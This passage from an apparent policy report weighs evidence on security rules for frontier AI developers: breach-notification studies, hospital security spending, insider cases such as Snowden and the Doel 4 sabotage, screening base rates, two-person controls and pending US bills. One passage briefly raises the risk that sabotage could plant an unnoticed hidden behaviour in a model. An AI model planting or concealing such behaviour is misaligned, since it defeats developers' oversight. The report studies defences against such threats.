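Kesari concludes that regulators are important and that market pressure alone is unlikely to deter breaches. Provisions that help consumers protect themselves had the largest effects, while those meant to punish companies through bad publicity may have backfired. The study shares the earlier one's weakness of relying on complaints from people who noticed a theft and chose to report it. A requirement to disclose minor breaches could increase complaints just by alarming people.

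Bad publicity may be a weak punishment for a breach. In 2014, criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) examined debit-card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks around when the breach was announced. Customers could most easily take their business elsewhere if a rival was nearby, so the researchers compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. They found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales.

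The study is less conclusive than its title suggests. The margin of error on sales was about 18% in either direction, so the study could have missed a 10% loss. The data on visits are more precise, and make a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study also covers only one company, and people who need timber may care less about security than a bank choosing an AI supplier. Still, it gives some support to the view that companies can survive a very public breach with little loss of business.

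### Why breach counts mislead

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed notification laws, and no later decrease in the misuse of data. They describe these results as precise estimates of zero effect, which held across different kinds of companies, breaches and laws.

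Public breach counts can mislead about the effect of a notification law, because the law also changes the share of breaches that companies disclose. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 40 of them. A new law improves security, so the number of breaches falls to 80, but companies now disclose half of them. The public count is still 40. If they disclosed three-quarters, the count would rise to 60, and the law would appear to have increased breaches by half when it had cut them by a fifth. For this reason, Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft instead, and argued that an analysis of breach numbers was unlikely to be useful.

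Greenwood and Vaaler's result is open to this objection. Their breach counts come from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a public list of breaches, according to Vaaler (2023), *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*. Even a precise estimate based on that list leaves out breaches that never reached it. The evidence on data misuse is less affected by this problem and also shows no improvement, so the study still seriously challenges the more optimistic ones.

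Comparisons between states also make any effect of notification laws look smaller, because the laws partly influenced states without them. A company must follow the law of the state where each customer lives, not the state where the breach happened. A retailer based in a state without a law still had to notify its customers in California, and might have improved its security everywhere as a result.

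Breach notices may also skew identity-theft reports by prompting more people to complain. Romanosky and colleagues tried to control for this by tracking how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft, and their result held.

The same problem would affect AI companies. A rule requiring them to search their old test runs, as Anthropic did in July 2026, would raise the number of known incidents, perhaps for several years, even if it made the companies safer. A regulator that judged the rule by that number would conclude that it had failed, and a company that wanted a good record would have a reason not to search for incidents.

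Insurance claims partly avoid the problem of unreported breaches, because a company that wants compensation has to tell its insurer about the loss. Supporters of Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed scheme that certifies basic defences such as firewalls and prompt software updates, point to lower claims among certified organisations. But certification is generally voluntary, and careful organisations are more likely to apply, so the scheme may not be the reason for their lower claims.

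That choice can have a large effect. Suppose careful companies have a 2% chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 10% chance, and certification changes neither figure. If 80% of certified companies are careful, compared with 30% of the rest, then 3.6% of certified companies and 7.6% of the others will make a claim each year. Certification would appear to halve the risk. Researchers could get a better answer by following the same companies before and after certification, or by studying companies that needed the certificate to win a contract.

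### What hospitals' security spending achieved

American hospitals provide the most detailed data on security itself, because surveys record their security tools and the law requires them to disclose breaches. In these data, more spending has not automatically meant fewer breaches.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared hospitals' security spending before any breach with their spending in response to one. Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, reports that the study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested in advance had fewer security failures. But each extra investment helped less where hospitals faced legal pressure, and Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investments achieve more than compulsory ones.

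An appendix to the study reports a version of the analysis that uses estimated costs for the security tools. Each extra unit of advance spending was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower without a legal mandate, but only about 1% lower with one. Opponents of regulation could reasonably cite this difference. In the same calculation, though, the mandate itself was associated with a failure rate about 79% lower for a hospital with no security spending, and the reduction shrank as spending rose.

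These findings are consistent if the law had already pushed hospitals to fix their easiest problems, leaving less for extra spending to achieve, as in Gordon and Loeb's model. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* gives another explanation, that hospitals under a mandate try to satisfy it instead of analysing their own threats. The data don't show which explanation is right. The 79% reduction is also suspiciously large, and probably reflects other differences between hospitals with and without a mandate. Hospitals that invest early may simply have better managers, and the study's statistical correction may not fully account for that.

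Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 known breaches. Contrary to their expectations, hospitals with more security technology were more likely to be breached. Each extra unit on their scale of security technology was associated with roughly 40% higher odds of a breach in the first year, and the gap tended to widen after that.

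They explain this by distinguishing symbolic from substantive adoption. Symbolic adopters buy security technology to satisfy regulators and the public but don't build it into their daily work, while substantive adopters train their staff and change their routines. Among symbolic adopters, having more security technology was associated with a breach risk that grew over time. Among substantive adopters, the risk levelled off after about a year but did not clearly fall. Small, old, for-profit and faith-based hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters, and teaching hospitals were less likely.

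The evidence for this persuasive idea is partly circular. The researchers' model sorted hospitals into two groups by the pattern of their breaches over time, and the researchers then labelled the group with the worsening pattern symbolic. They did not visit the hospitals to see how they used their technology. Because the labels were based on breaches, the symbolic group would be expected to have more of them. The hospitals' characteristics give the labels some independent support, though a small, old hospital might have more breaches for other reasons, such as a lack of money. The link between technology and breaches could also exist because hospitals buy more tools when attackers target them, or because better tools detect breaches that other hospitals miss.

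Two other studies are more directly relevant to frontier developers. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security in those with mature security operations. Kroll (2014), the security company whose surveys supplied the data, reported that compliance improved protection at the hospitals with the weakest security. Kroll has a commercial interest in that result, but the pattern makes sense, because a minimum standard changes little for an organisation that already exceeds it.

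The other study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), examined hospitals that formally declared that they met federal conditions for using electronic records, which included protecting the data. It found no link between this declaration and breaches by malicious insiders. A declaration is a weak form of requirement, so the finding is little evidence about strict access controls. But it suggests that a general security certificate may not stop a dishonest employee. The Temple summary of the 2014 study similarly reports that security investments had more effect on attacks from outside than on failures within the hospital.

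### How much carries over to frontier developers

Of the lessons from other industries, the need to check compliance applies best to AI. Defence suppliers and hospitals both overstated their compliance when nobody checked, and AI companies face the same temptation. Health regulators were defeated by having only sixty investigators for a million organisations, but there are few frontier developers, and sixty investigators could know ten companies very well. Finding inspectors with the right expertise would be harder than finding enough of them, since they would have to understand training clusters and AI companies pay such people far more than a government does.

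However, the AI industry has so few companies that governments can't expect statistical proof that a security rule works. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of a serious theft every year, and a new rule halves that chance. The expected number of thefts falls from one a year to one every two years. Even if researchers knew about every theft, they would need more than 40 years of records before the rule, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck.

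Frontier developers resemble the mature hospitals in some respects, because they employ skilled security teams and can afford good tools. If the resemblance holds, a basic standard will add little besides paperwork. But in 2026 OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, and Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. A requirement that covered those basics might have helped both companies, since a company that grows very quickly can be wealthy without having mature security habits.

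The attackers differ much more. Identity thieves want any usable data and will often move on if one company is well defended. A spy agency that wants a particular model can't get it elsewhere, so it will keep trying and look for weaknesses the rules don't cover. A measure that stops most criminals may only delay a spy agency. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Li and others which found that security spending reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones, because skilled hackers treated the spending as a clue to where valuable data was. This matters less for frontier developers, since spies already know where the best models are.

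The evidence from notification laws applies only partly to AI labs. If a company reports that its weights were stolen, the public can't protect itself the way bank customers can after a breach, but a government can warn other developers about the method and prepare for misuse. Kesari's finding on regulators therefore seems more relevant than the findings on consumer notices, and it gives some support to the EU's system, under which companies report to officials rather than the public. The result for low-risk breaches suggests some caution about making companies report every minor event, though that result may be due to consumer alarm, which confidential reports would not cause.

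These studies count stolen data and its misuse, not sabotage, so they would not include a hospital whose records someone had secretly altered. The chemical, electricity and nuclear regimes do aim to prevent sabotage, but the comparison by Mitch and colleagues contains no figures on whether they succeed. Sabotage that causes an explosion or a blackout is also obvious, whereas an AI developer might never notice a hidden behaviour planted in its model.

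Theft and sabotage at AI companies are too rare and too well hidden to count, so tests of protection are a more promising source of evidence. Specialists could run mock attacks, such as those Banerjee and Aarne propose, before and after a developer adopts a new control. These tests would produce results within months, though they would only show whether the control stops the testers, who may be less skilled and less patient than a foreign intelligence service. That would still be more than anyone knows about most of the regimes in the table.

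## Do vetting and insider-threat programmes catch insiders?

Vetting means checking people before giving them access to something valuable. Running an insider-threat programme means monitoring staff afterwards and asking colleagues to report worrying behaviour. Intelligence agencies, armies and nuclear plants have done both for decades, under much stricter rules than AI companies face, and they have still missed people who did serious damage.

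Known failures of vetting and monitoring are a biased sample. A leak makes the news, but a spy who fails a background check, or never applies because of it, usually doesn't. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the known failures, because they don't show how many attempts were prevented. They can still show where the checks fail.

### Three leaks of classified documents

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents and sent them to WikiLeaks. Army investigators reportedly saw nothing wrong with the decision to grant her a security clearance. According to O'Brien's *Investigations*, they thought something had happened in her personal life after she enlisted. The Army missed later chances to prevent the leak. A mental-health specialist had advised against sending Manning to Iraq, and CBS News reported that her immediate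 supervisors did not follow the procedures for overseeing the secure area where she worked.

President Obama responded in October 2011 by ordering every agency with a classified network to run an insider-threat programme. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, agencies had also cut the number of people who could copy files to removable media, such as discs and memory sticks, and were starting to tie each person's access to their role. Homeland Security Today reported that Congress's auditors later found a mixed record at the Defense Department.

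Agencies were still working on these reforms in 2013, when Edward Snowden took a large collection of documents from the National Security Agency (NSA). Snowden was a system administrator with a top-secret clearance, and the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said there had been no red flags, according to Rappler. Alexander then required a second administrator to be present whenever an administrator accessed or moved key information. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes him as saying the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

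The White House's *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures* (2014) required other agencies to adopt similar rules by December 2014. A second person had to approve most copying from a classified network to removable media, and agencies had to store logs of administrators' actions where the administrators couldn't reach them. The memo also ordered "continuous evaluation", meaning automated checks of government and commercial records between formal reviews of a person's clearance. It acknowledged that technical fixes alone could not fully deal with a determined insider.

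The DOD Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the NSA had completed four of seven key security steps, including two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, according to Government Executive (2017). The agency had not fully introduced technology to oversee its administrators. It had also not effectively reduced their number, although Alexander had announced in 2013 that he would cut it by 90%.

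Jack Teixeira, who worked in IT for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also had a top-secret clearance. He posted classified documents on the chat service Discord until his arrest in April 2023. Supervisors had warned him about looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, but he kept his access. The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation* reports that those punished included the commander of his intelligence wing. Nine years after the memo, the government had better tools for spotting someone like Teixeira, but his own unit had spotted him without them and didn't act firmly enough.

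### The anthrax letters and the Doel 4 reactor

In autumn 2001 someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, write that the best available evidence points to Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the Army's infectious-disease institute. They think he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in a vaccine he had helped develop, and that he may not have meant to hurt anyone. Ivins died in 2008, so no court has tested that conclusion.

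American rules at the time mainly controlled the transfer of dangerous pathogens between laboratories. In 2002 Congress required laboratories that held these pathogens to register, and the FBI to check everyone with access. Since 2013, laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens have also had to assess whether staff are suitable and keep monitoring them. The FBI's search of criminal and terrorism records would probably not have stopped a respected government scientist, so the 2013 rule fits the case better. No similar attack from an American laboratory has become public since, but such attacks were so rare before 2001 that this is weak evidence that either rule works.

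On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 nuclear plant in Belgium opened a valve by hand and drained 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The turbine seized and the reactor shut down automatically. It stayed shut for more than four months, at a cost of almost €100 million, according to Belga's *Security experts gather in Brussels to discuss insider threats in nuclear sector*. A 2011 decree already governed security certificates for Belgian nuclear workers.

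The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that, after seven years, investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, but they charged nobody. There were no cameras near the valve involved, and one person could go there alone. After the sabotage, the regulator ordered more cameras, a new badge system and a "four eyes" rule at all Belgian nuclear power stations, according to the same newspaper's *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. The rule lets staff enter certain areas only in pairs.

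Of the five cases, this one should worry a frontier developer most. The damage was obvious within the hour and the suspects were limited to people with access, yet the police couldn't identify the culprit. Sabotage of a model could be much harder to notice, and a company without reliable records would have even less evidence than the police did.

Belgian screening does remove some people. The Guardian's *Belgium steps up security at nuclear sites in wake of attacks* reported that four people with access to another plant, Tihange, lost their passes in March 2016 as part of routine monitoring. It is not known whether any of them would have done harm, which is a common problem when counting the successes of vetting.

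### Warning signs and why people ignore them

Bunn and Sagan drew ten lessons from cases at nuclear sites, banks, intelligence agencies and bodyguard units. They chose cases where something had gone badly wrong, so the collection can't show how often programmes fail, but similar mistakes appear in very different organisations.

One mistake is to assume that carefully selected staff must be loyal. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear facility before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Guards carried out 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites. Frontier developers also hire selectively and think of their staff as an elite with a mission, so they may make the same mistake.

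Organisations also overlook behaviour that should alarm them. Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, told colleagues for years that he approved of suicide bombing, and in 2009 he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and his colleagues knew that he would soon transfer to another base. His formal evaluations were all positive. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each wrongly believed that the other was watching his emails to a known extremist.

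Hasan's case shows that a monitoring programme needs someone with the authority and incentive to act on a report. An AI company faces a similar problem if the report is about a leading researcher in the middle of an important training run.

An insider may also know how the programme works. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his own name to check whether he was under investigation. He also avoided jobs that required a lie-detector test. Bunn and Sagan therefore want the people who know most about the defences to be monitored most closely. At a frontier developer, those people would include the security team.

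Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Of these insiders, 97% had already come to the attention of supervisors or colleagues for worrying behaviour, and 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. They conclude that dealing with complaints and with managers who bully staff is a fairly cheap way to improve security. That seems right, and it would be worth doing even if no employee were planning an attack.

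### Why a good test mostly flags honest people

The 97% figure describes only people who turned out to be saboteurs, so it doesn't show that saboteurs are easy to find. That depends largely on how many other employees behave the same way. *Aftercare Guidelines* (De Laet, 2024), written for Belgium's nuclear regulator, lists job dissatisfaction, money problems, social isolation and difficulty accepting criticism among the possible signs of an insider. If a fifth of a company's 5,000 employees showed at least one of these in a given year, the programme would have 1,000 people to look into.

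Even a much more accurate test has this problem. Suppose that five of the 5,000 employees are hostile, and that a screen catches 80% of hostile employees and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It will flag four of the five hostile employees and about 250 of the 4,995 honest ones. The chance that a flagged person is hostile is:

4 / (4 + 250) ≈ 1.6%

In this hypothetical example, more than 98% of the people under suspicion are innocent, and one hostile employee has passed the screening. The rarity of offenders causes the same problem for software that looks for unreported training runs.

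The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to security screening. Its hypothetical example had 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research supports. Examiners could set the test either to catch more spies or to wrongly flag fewer innocent employees.

| Screen | Hostile staff caught | Honest staff flagged | Flagged people who are hostile |
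|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical screen, 5,000 staff | 4 of 5 | About 250 | 1 in 64 |
| Sensitive polygraph, 10,000 staff | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Cautious polygraph, 10,000 staff | 2 of 10 | 39 | 1 in 21 |

The council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. All 57 usable studies tested people about a specific event, usually a mock crime, which is an easier task than finding out whether someone has ever betrayed a secret. A trained spy may also be able to beat the test, and Aldrich Ames, who sold CIA secrets to Moscow, passed his polygraph.

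The council thought that polygraphs probably deter some violations and draw out some confessions if people believe in them, whatever their real accuracy. But it also warned that overconfidence in the test could lead an agency to relax its other defences. In 2009, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* still listed both expanding and ending that department's polygraph programme among the options for Congress. American law bars most private employers from using the test, so for AI companies it matters mainly as the best-studied example of screening.

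Screening can be useful despite false alarms. If each of the 254 people flagged in the hypothetical company takes a week to investigate, about five investigators could finish in a year, which a frontier developer can afford. It is harder to tell the four hostile people from the 250 flagged wrongly. A second screen that was just as accurate, and made its mistakes independently, would leave about 16 people, three of them hostile. But two screens that both look for anxiety or debt will wrongly flag many of the same people.

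What happens after someone is flagged therefore matters a great deal. The National Research Council wanted agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for dismissal. De Laet recommends a "no blame" culture in which a report can lead to help for a colleague who is struggling. An offer of help does little harm to someone who was never a threat, whereas a suspension could end their career.

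Too many false alarms can also wear out the people who answer them. At Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, a new system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences there and hammered on the wall of the storage building before any guard investigated. The protesters were outsiders, but a team that reviews alerts about employees could become just as tired of false alarms.

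### Do two-person rules and narrow access do better?

In theory, two-person approval and narrow access have a big advantage over vetting, because they work even when nobody knows who the hostile employee is. Suppose the hypothetical company lets only 100 of its 5,000 employees reach the model weights. If it chose them without regard to loyalty, there is about a 10% chance that any of the five hostile employees is among them. The risk is higher in practice, because a real spy would try to get into the group. Narrow access also makes vetting more practical, since screening 100 people would produce about five false alarms instead of 250.

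Suppose a hostile employee needs a colleague's approval to copy something. If the system picks the colleague at random from the other 4,999, the chance of picking another hostile one is less than 0.1%. If colleagues approve one request in ten without reading it, the insider's chance of success is about 10%. Careless approval is therefore a much bigger weakness than collusion, at least when the insider can't choose who approves.

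Conspiracies do happen, however, and made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In 1998 a group of insiders at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Russia's security service claimed credit for stopping them, which makes this one of the few prevented attempts that the public knows about.

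Coercion can also defeat a two-person rule. Northern Bank in Belfast had a vault that two managers had to open together. In 2004, thieves took the families of two managers hostage and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. No background check would have helped, since the managers were acting to protect their families. Delaying the vault's opening, or requiring approval from someone at another site, might have helped.

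No case or study cited here directly compares vetting with access limits. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have only limited empirical support. Sabotage like that at Doel is too rare to show whether the "four eyes" rule works. The NSA introduced two-person controls together with several other reforms, so nobody can isolate the controls' effect.

Physical and technical limits are at least easier to test. A company can ask someone to try to copy a file without approval and see whether they succeed. Tests of these limits have exposed serious weaknesses. Researchers tried 120 types of tamper-evident seal and defeated every one without detection, in about five minutes on average. But the tests need to be independent. The contractor that guarded Y-12 told its officers up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target, and received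 bonuses for the results.

On balance, access limits look like the better first investment for protecting model weights. They cover careless and coerced staff as well as hostile ones, and a company can check whether they work. But they are expensive. Schneier's *Protecting Against Leakers* estimates that two-person control can double personnel costs, and argues that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people.

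Vetting matters more for algorithmic insights, which people can pass on in conversation. A company can limit how many people know these insights, but otherwise it has to rely on choosing trustworthy people and giving them reasons to stay loyal.

### Foreign-born researchers

Frontier developers in the United States depend heavily on researchers born in other countries, including China. A vetting programme that treats nationality as a warning sign would mostly flag honest people, even under very unfavourable assumptions about foreigners.

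Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 employees are foreign nationals, including four of the five hostile employees. A foreign national is then six times as likely to be hostile as anyone else, but 99.8% of the foreign nationals are honest. If the company excluded them all, it would lose 1,996 honest employees and still have one hostile one. Some of those honest employees would probably join competitors abroad and legally take much of what they know with them.

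Manning, Snowden, Teixeira, Ames and Hanssen were all born in the United States, which shows that citizenship does not guarantee someone will protect secrets. Their cases are limited evidence on whether foreign nationals pose a greater risk, because jobs with access to American secrets usually require citizenship.

Misplaced suspicion can do lasting harm. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, spent months in solitary confinement after the government accused him of taking nuclear secrets. Bunn and Sagan note that no court found proof that he had meant to share them with China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised for his treatment. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a campaign against espionage called the China Initiative, which it ended after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese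 descent.

Screening methods can have this bias built in. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph in ways that look like lying. People who know their colleagues suspect them may also seem nervous in an ordinary security interview.

Ignoring real warning signs for fear of seeming prejudiced is also dangerous. Some of Hasan's fellow officers worried that disciplining a Muslim officer for his statements would look like discrimination. De Laet advises organisations to define in advance the behaviour they are looking for. This would help with both problems, as long as the company applies the definition to everyone. A researcher's undisclosed payments from a foreign firm are a good reason to investigate, whatever the researcher's nationality.

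### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can look like a thief to a security team, because both may open documents outside their normal work, copy them and contact people outside the company. Common Dreams (2013) reported critics' charge that the NSA's plan to cut 90% of its administrators was meant to remove potential whistleblowers and human conscience from the agency. The plan also had a security purpose. Critics and officials disagreed about whether Snowden was a whistleblower or a traitor.

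Monitoring staff can discourage whistleblowing, which matters more at AI companies because outsiders learn much of what they know about safety from employees. California requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously, but a log of every file an employee opens may reveal who made a report. Employees who know about the log may then choose not to report dangers. Monitoring could therefore help protect the company's model weights but make it harder for anyone to learn that the company was neglecting another danger.

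A company can reduce this conflict by running the reporting channel outside the systems it monitors, and by preventing managers from searching the logs to find out who made a complaint. A regulator that accepts confidential reports also gives employees less reason to copy documents in bulk. These measures would also protect the security programme, which relies on colleagues reporting concerns about each other. De Laet warns that people don't report when they fear sanctions.

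### Should governments help with vetting?

The main case for government help is that a company can't search intelligence records for an applicant's links to a foreign service. Martin and Mercer write that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside group, such as a hostile state's intelligence agency, recruits and directs them. Governments collect information on those groups.

The cost of vetting would be modest. In 2013 Schneier put the cost of a top-secret clearance at about $4,000. At that rate, checking the 170 or so people in RAND's example for SL3 would cost $680,000, and checking all 5,000 employees of the hypothetical company would cost $20 million. Delay is probably a bigger problem, since a good researcher may not wait months for permission to start work.

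Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all passed government vetting. De Laet calls screening a snapshot of a person's situation at one moment, and people change. This is a good reason not to rely on clearances, but only a weak reason to drop them. Millions of Americans hold clearances, so a few famous leaks show very little about the failure rate, and none of the three leakers is known to have been a foreign agent when the government cleared them.

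A stronger objection is that government vetting is poorly suited to AI companies' staff. Officials find it hardest to check people who grew up in countries that won't share records, and might refuse them because information is missing. They might also rely on secret intelligence that the applicant can't challenge. And a government that can block hiring at a private company gains influence over it, which some of the company's researchers may consider a danger in itself.

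Limiting the checks to people who can copy or alter the weights would avoid much of this. The government could tell the company about specific concerns and let it decide what to do, and the employee could appeal. The company would then get information it can't get for itself, and citizenship wouldn't become a condition of working in AI. The checks wouldn't protect against an employee who becomes hostile, careless or frightened two years later, so the company would still need its own limits on what any one person can do.

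## Which form of oversight would address which failure, and at what cost?

A company can limit what any one employee may do and then relax the limits when they become inconvenient. Mitch and colleagues sketched four ways to make that less likely: binding government standards, authorisation for companies that sell to federal agencies, certification by the industry, and voluntary cooperation. Their designs are hypothetical, but members of Congress, OpenAI and a conservative think tank have made proposals that resemble parts of them.

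### RAND's four options

Binding standards would need an Act of Congress. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that now tests models by agreement, would become a regulator with power to write security rules and enforce them. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions and set the thresholds. Mitch and colleagues offer these as an illustration:

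| Training compute | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Write a security plan that can hold off states; accept regular audits and government penetration tests; report continuously |
| 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | Write a plan that meets a baseline of detailed rules; accept yearly audits |
| Less than 10^23 FLOP | Register its models, meet the baseline and certify its own compliance |

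The baseline, at roughly SL3, would specify controls and how to implement them. Above it, the regulator would set goals at SL3 to SL4, such as keeping state hackers away from the weights, and let the company choose how to meet them.

A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report a serious incident, and would summarise lesser ones every quarter. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare the plan with what people do. Hackers from the NSA or CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, would try to break in. Employees could report violations to the regulator in confidence.

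| Violation | Example | Illustrative penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documents, or a late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 each |
| Significant | Repeated failure to adopt core controls | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure, wilful negligence or compromised sensitive systems | From $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until fixed |

Total penalties would be capped at a fixed share of annual revenue, for instance 2%. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days of daily penalties. The regulator could also halt training or deployment, which would probably deter a company racing its competitors more than the fine would.

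But the regulator would fine a company only if it failed to carry out a corrective plan, which might allow 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days for a moderate one. A company could therefore save money by waiting for an inspector to find the fault. Mitch and colleagues report that existing regimes are similarly lenient because they are meant more to get faults fixed than to punish. This approach works for faults that stay harmless until the inspection but badly for model weights, because nobody can recover a copy stolen in the meantime.

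The lowest tier also looks like a mistake. It has no lower limit, so read literally, it would require a university team that trained a small model to meet rules resembling SL3, for which RAND suggested a security team of at least two dozen people.

Authorisation for federal use would not need a new law. The White House budget office would issue a policy, purchasing rules would add it to contracts, and an extension of FedRAMP, the existing approval scheme for cloud services, would handle authorisation. At present, a developer can offer a model to agencies through an approved cloud service without applying all of that service's controls where it builds the model. The new scheme would cover that development environment. An accredited assessor chosen by the developer would test the environment's security, and approval would last perhaps two years.

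The required protection would depend on the government's data: up to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and SL5 for secret intelligence and military decisions. SL5 is probably still years away, so agencies would have to keep frontier models away from their secrets until developers reached it, or grant exceptions that defeat the purpose of the requirement.

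Under industry certification, companies would form a consortium, agree on standards, hire accredited auditors and publish a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's findings. If a member ignored them, the consortium could withdraw its certificate and publish its failings. Companies might take their own rules more seriously than a government's, but they could also leave. Mitch and colleagues point out that industry-run regimes elsewhere have relied on powers granted by governments.

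Voluntary cooperation, the fourth option, consists of the shared intelligence, testing and vetting help described earlier. It has no penalties.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

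These ratings are the researchers' judgements, informed by case studies and interviews, without cost estimates. The original rates how well each option limits the burden, so the last column here reverses those ratings. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the burden of certification as moderate. The security and compliance columns are identical, which suggests that the security rating mostly reflects how many companies each option would bind. A binding regime with weak rules or only ten inspectors would not deserve a "high" rating for security.

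### What people have proposed in Washington

In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI asks Congress to turn what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common into national law, and to override state laws on the same risks. Developers would have to adopt "cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights", hire an independent auditor every year, and report unauthorised access to sensitive weights. The proposed reporting rule would improve on California's law, which counts such access only if somebody gets hurt.

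But the security duty is one sentence long and sets no level of protection. The reporting duty concerns incidents "involving deployed models". The main model in the Hugging Face breach a month later was one OpenAI never intended to release, so the company could have argued that its own proposed rule did not apply.

The blueprint would also require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the tests ran late. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a clause-by-clause review for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this makes the mandatory test close to advisory. Anthropic's rival framework would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

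Khan's main worry is that developers might face neither state nor federal rules for a time. Congress can override state laws in a day, but the auditors, test methods and definitions that the federal system needs would take years to create. Khan also questions the reliance on private auditors whom the companies pay. There are about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

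In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required the leading developers to be audited twice a year. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would also have extended until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.

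Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Its sponsors then moved the part on frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors. Its main duties would be risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, scaled to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supported the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure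 that would require independent audits of AI models*. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

None of this has become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, and it now has two competitors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

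| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
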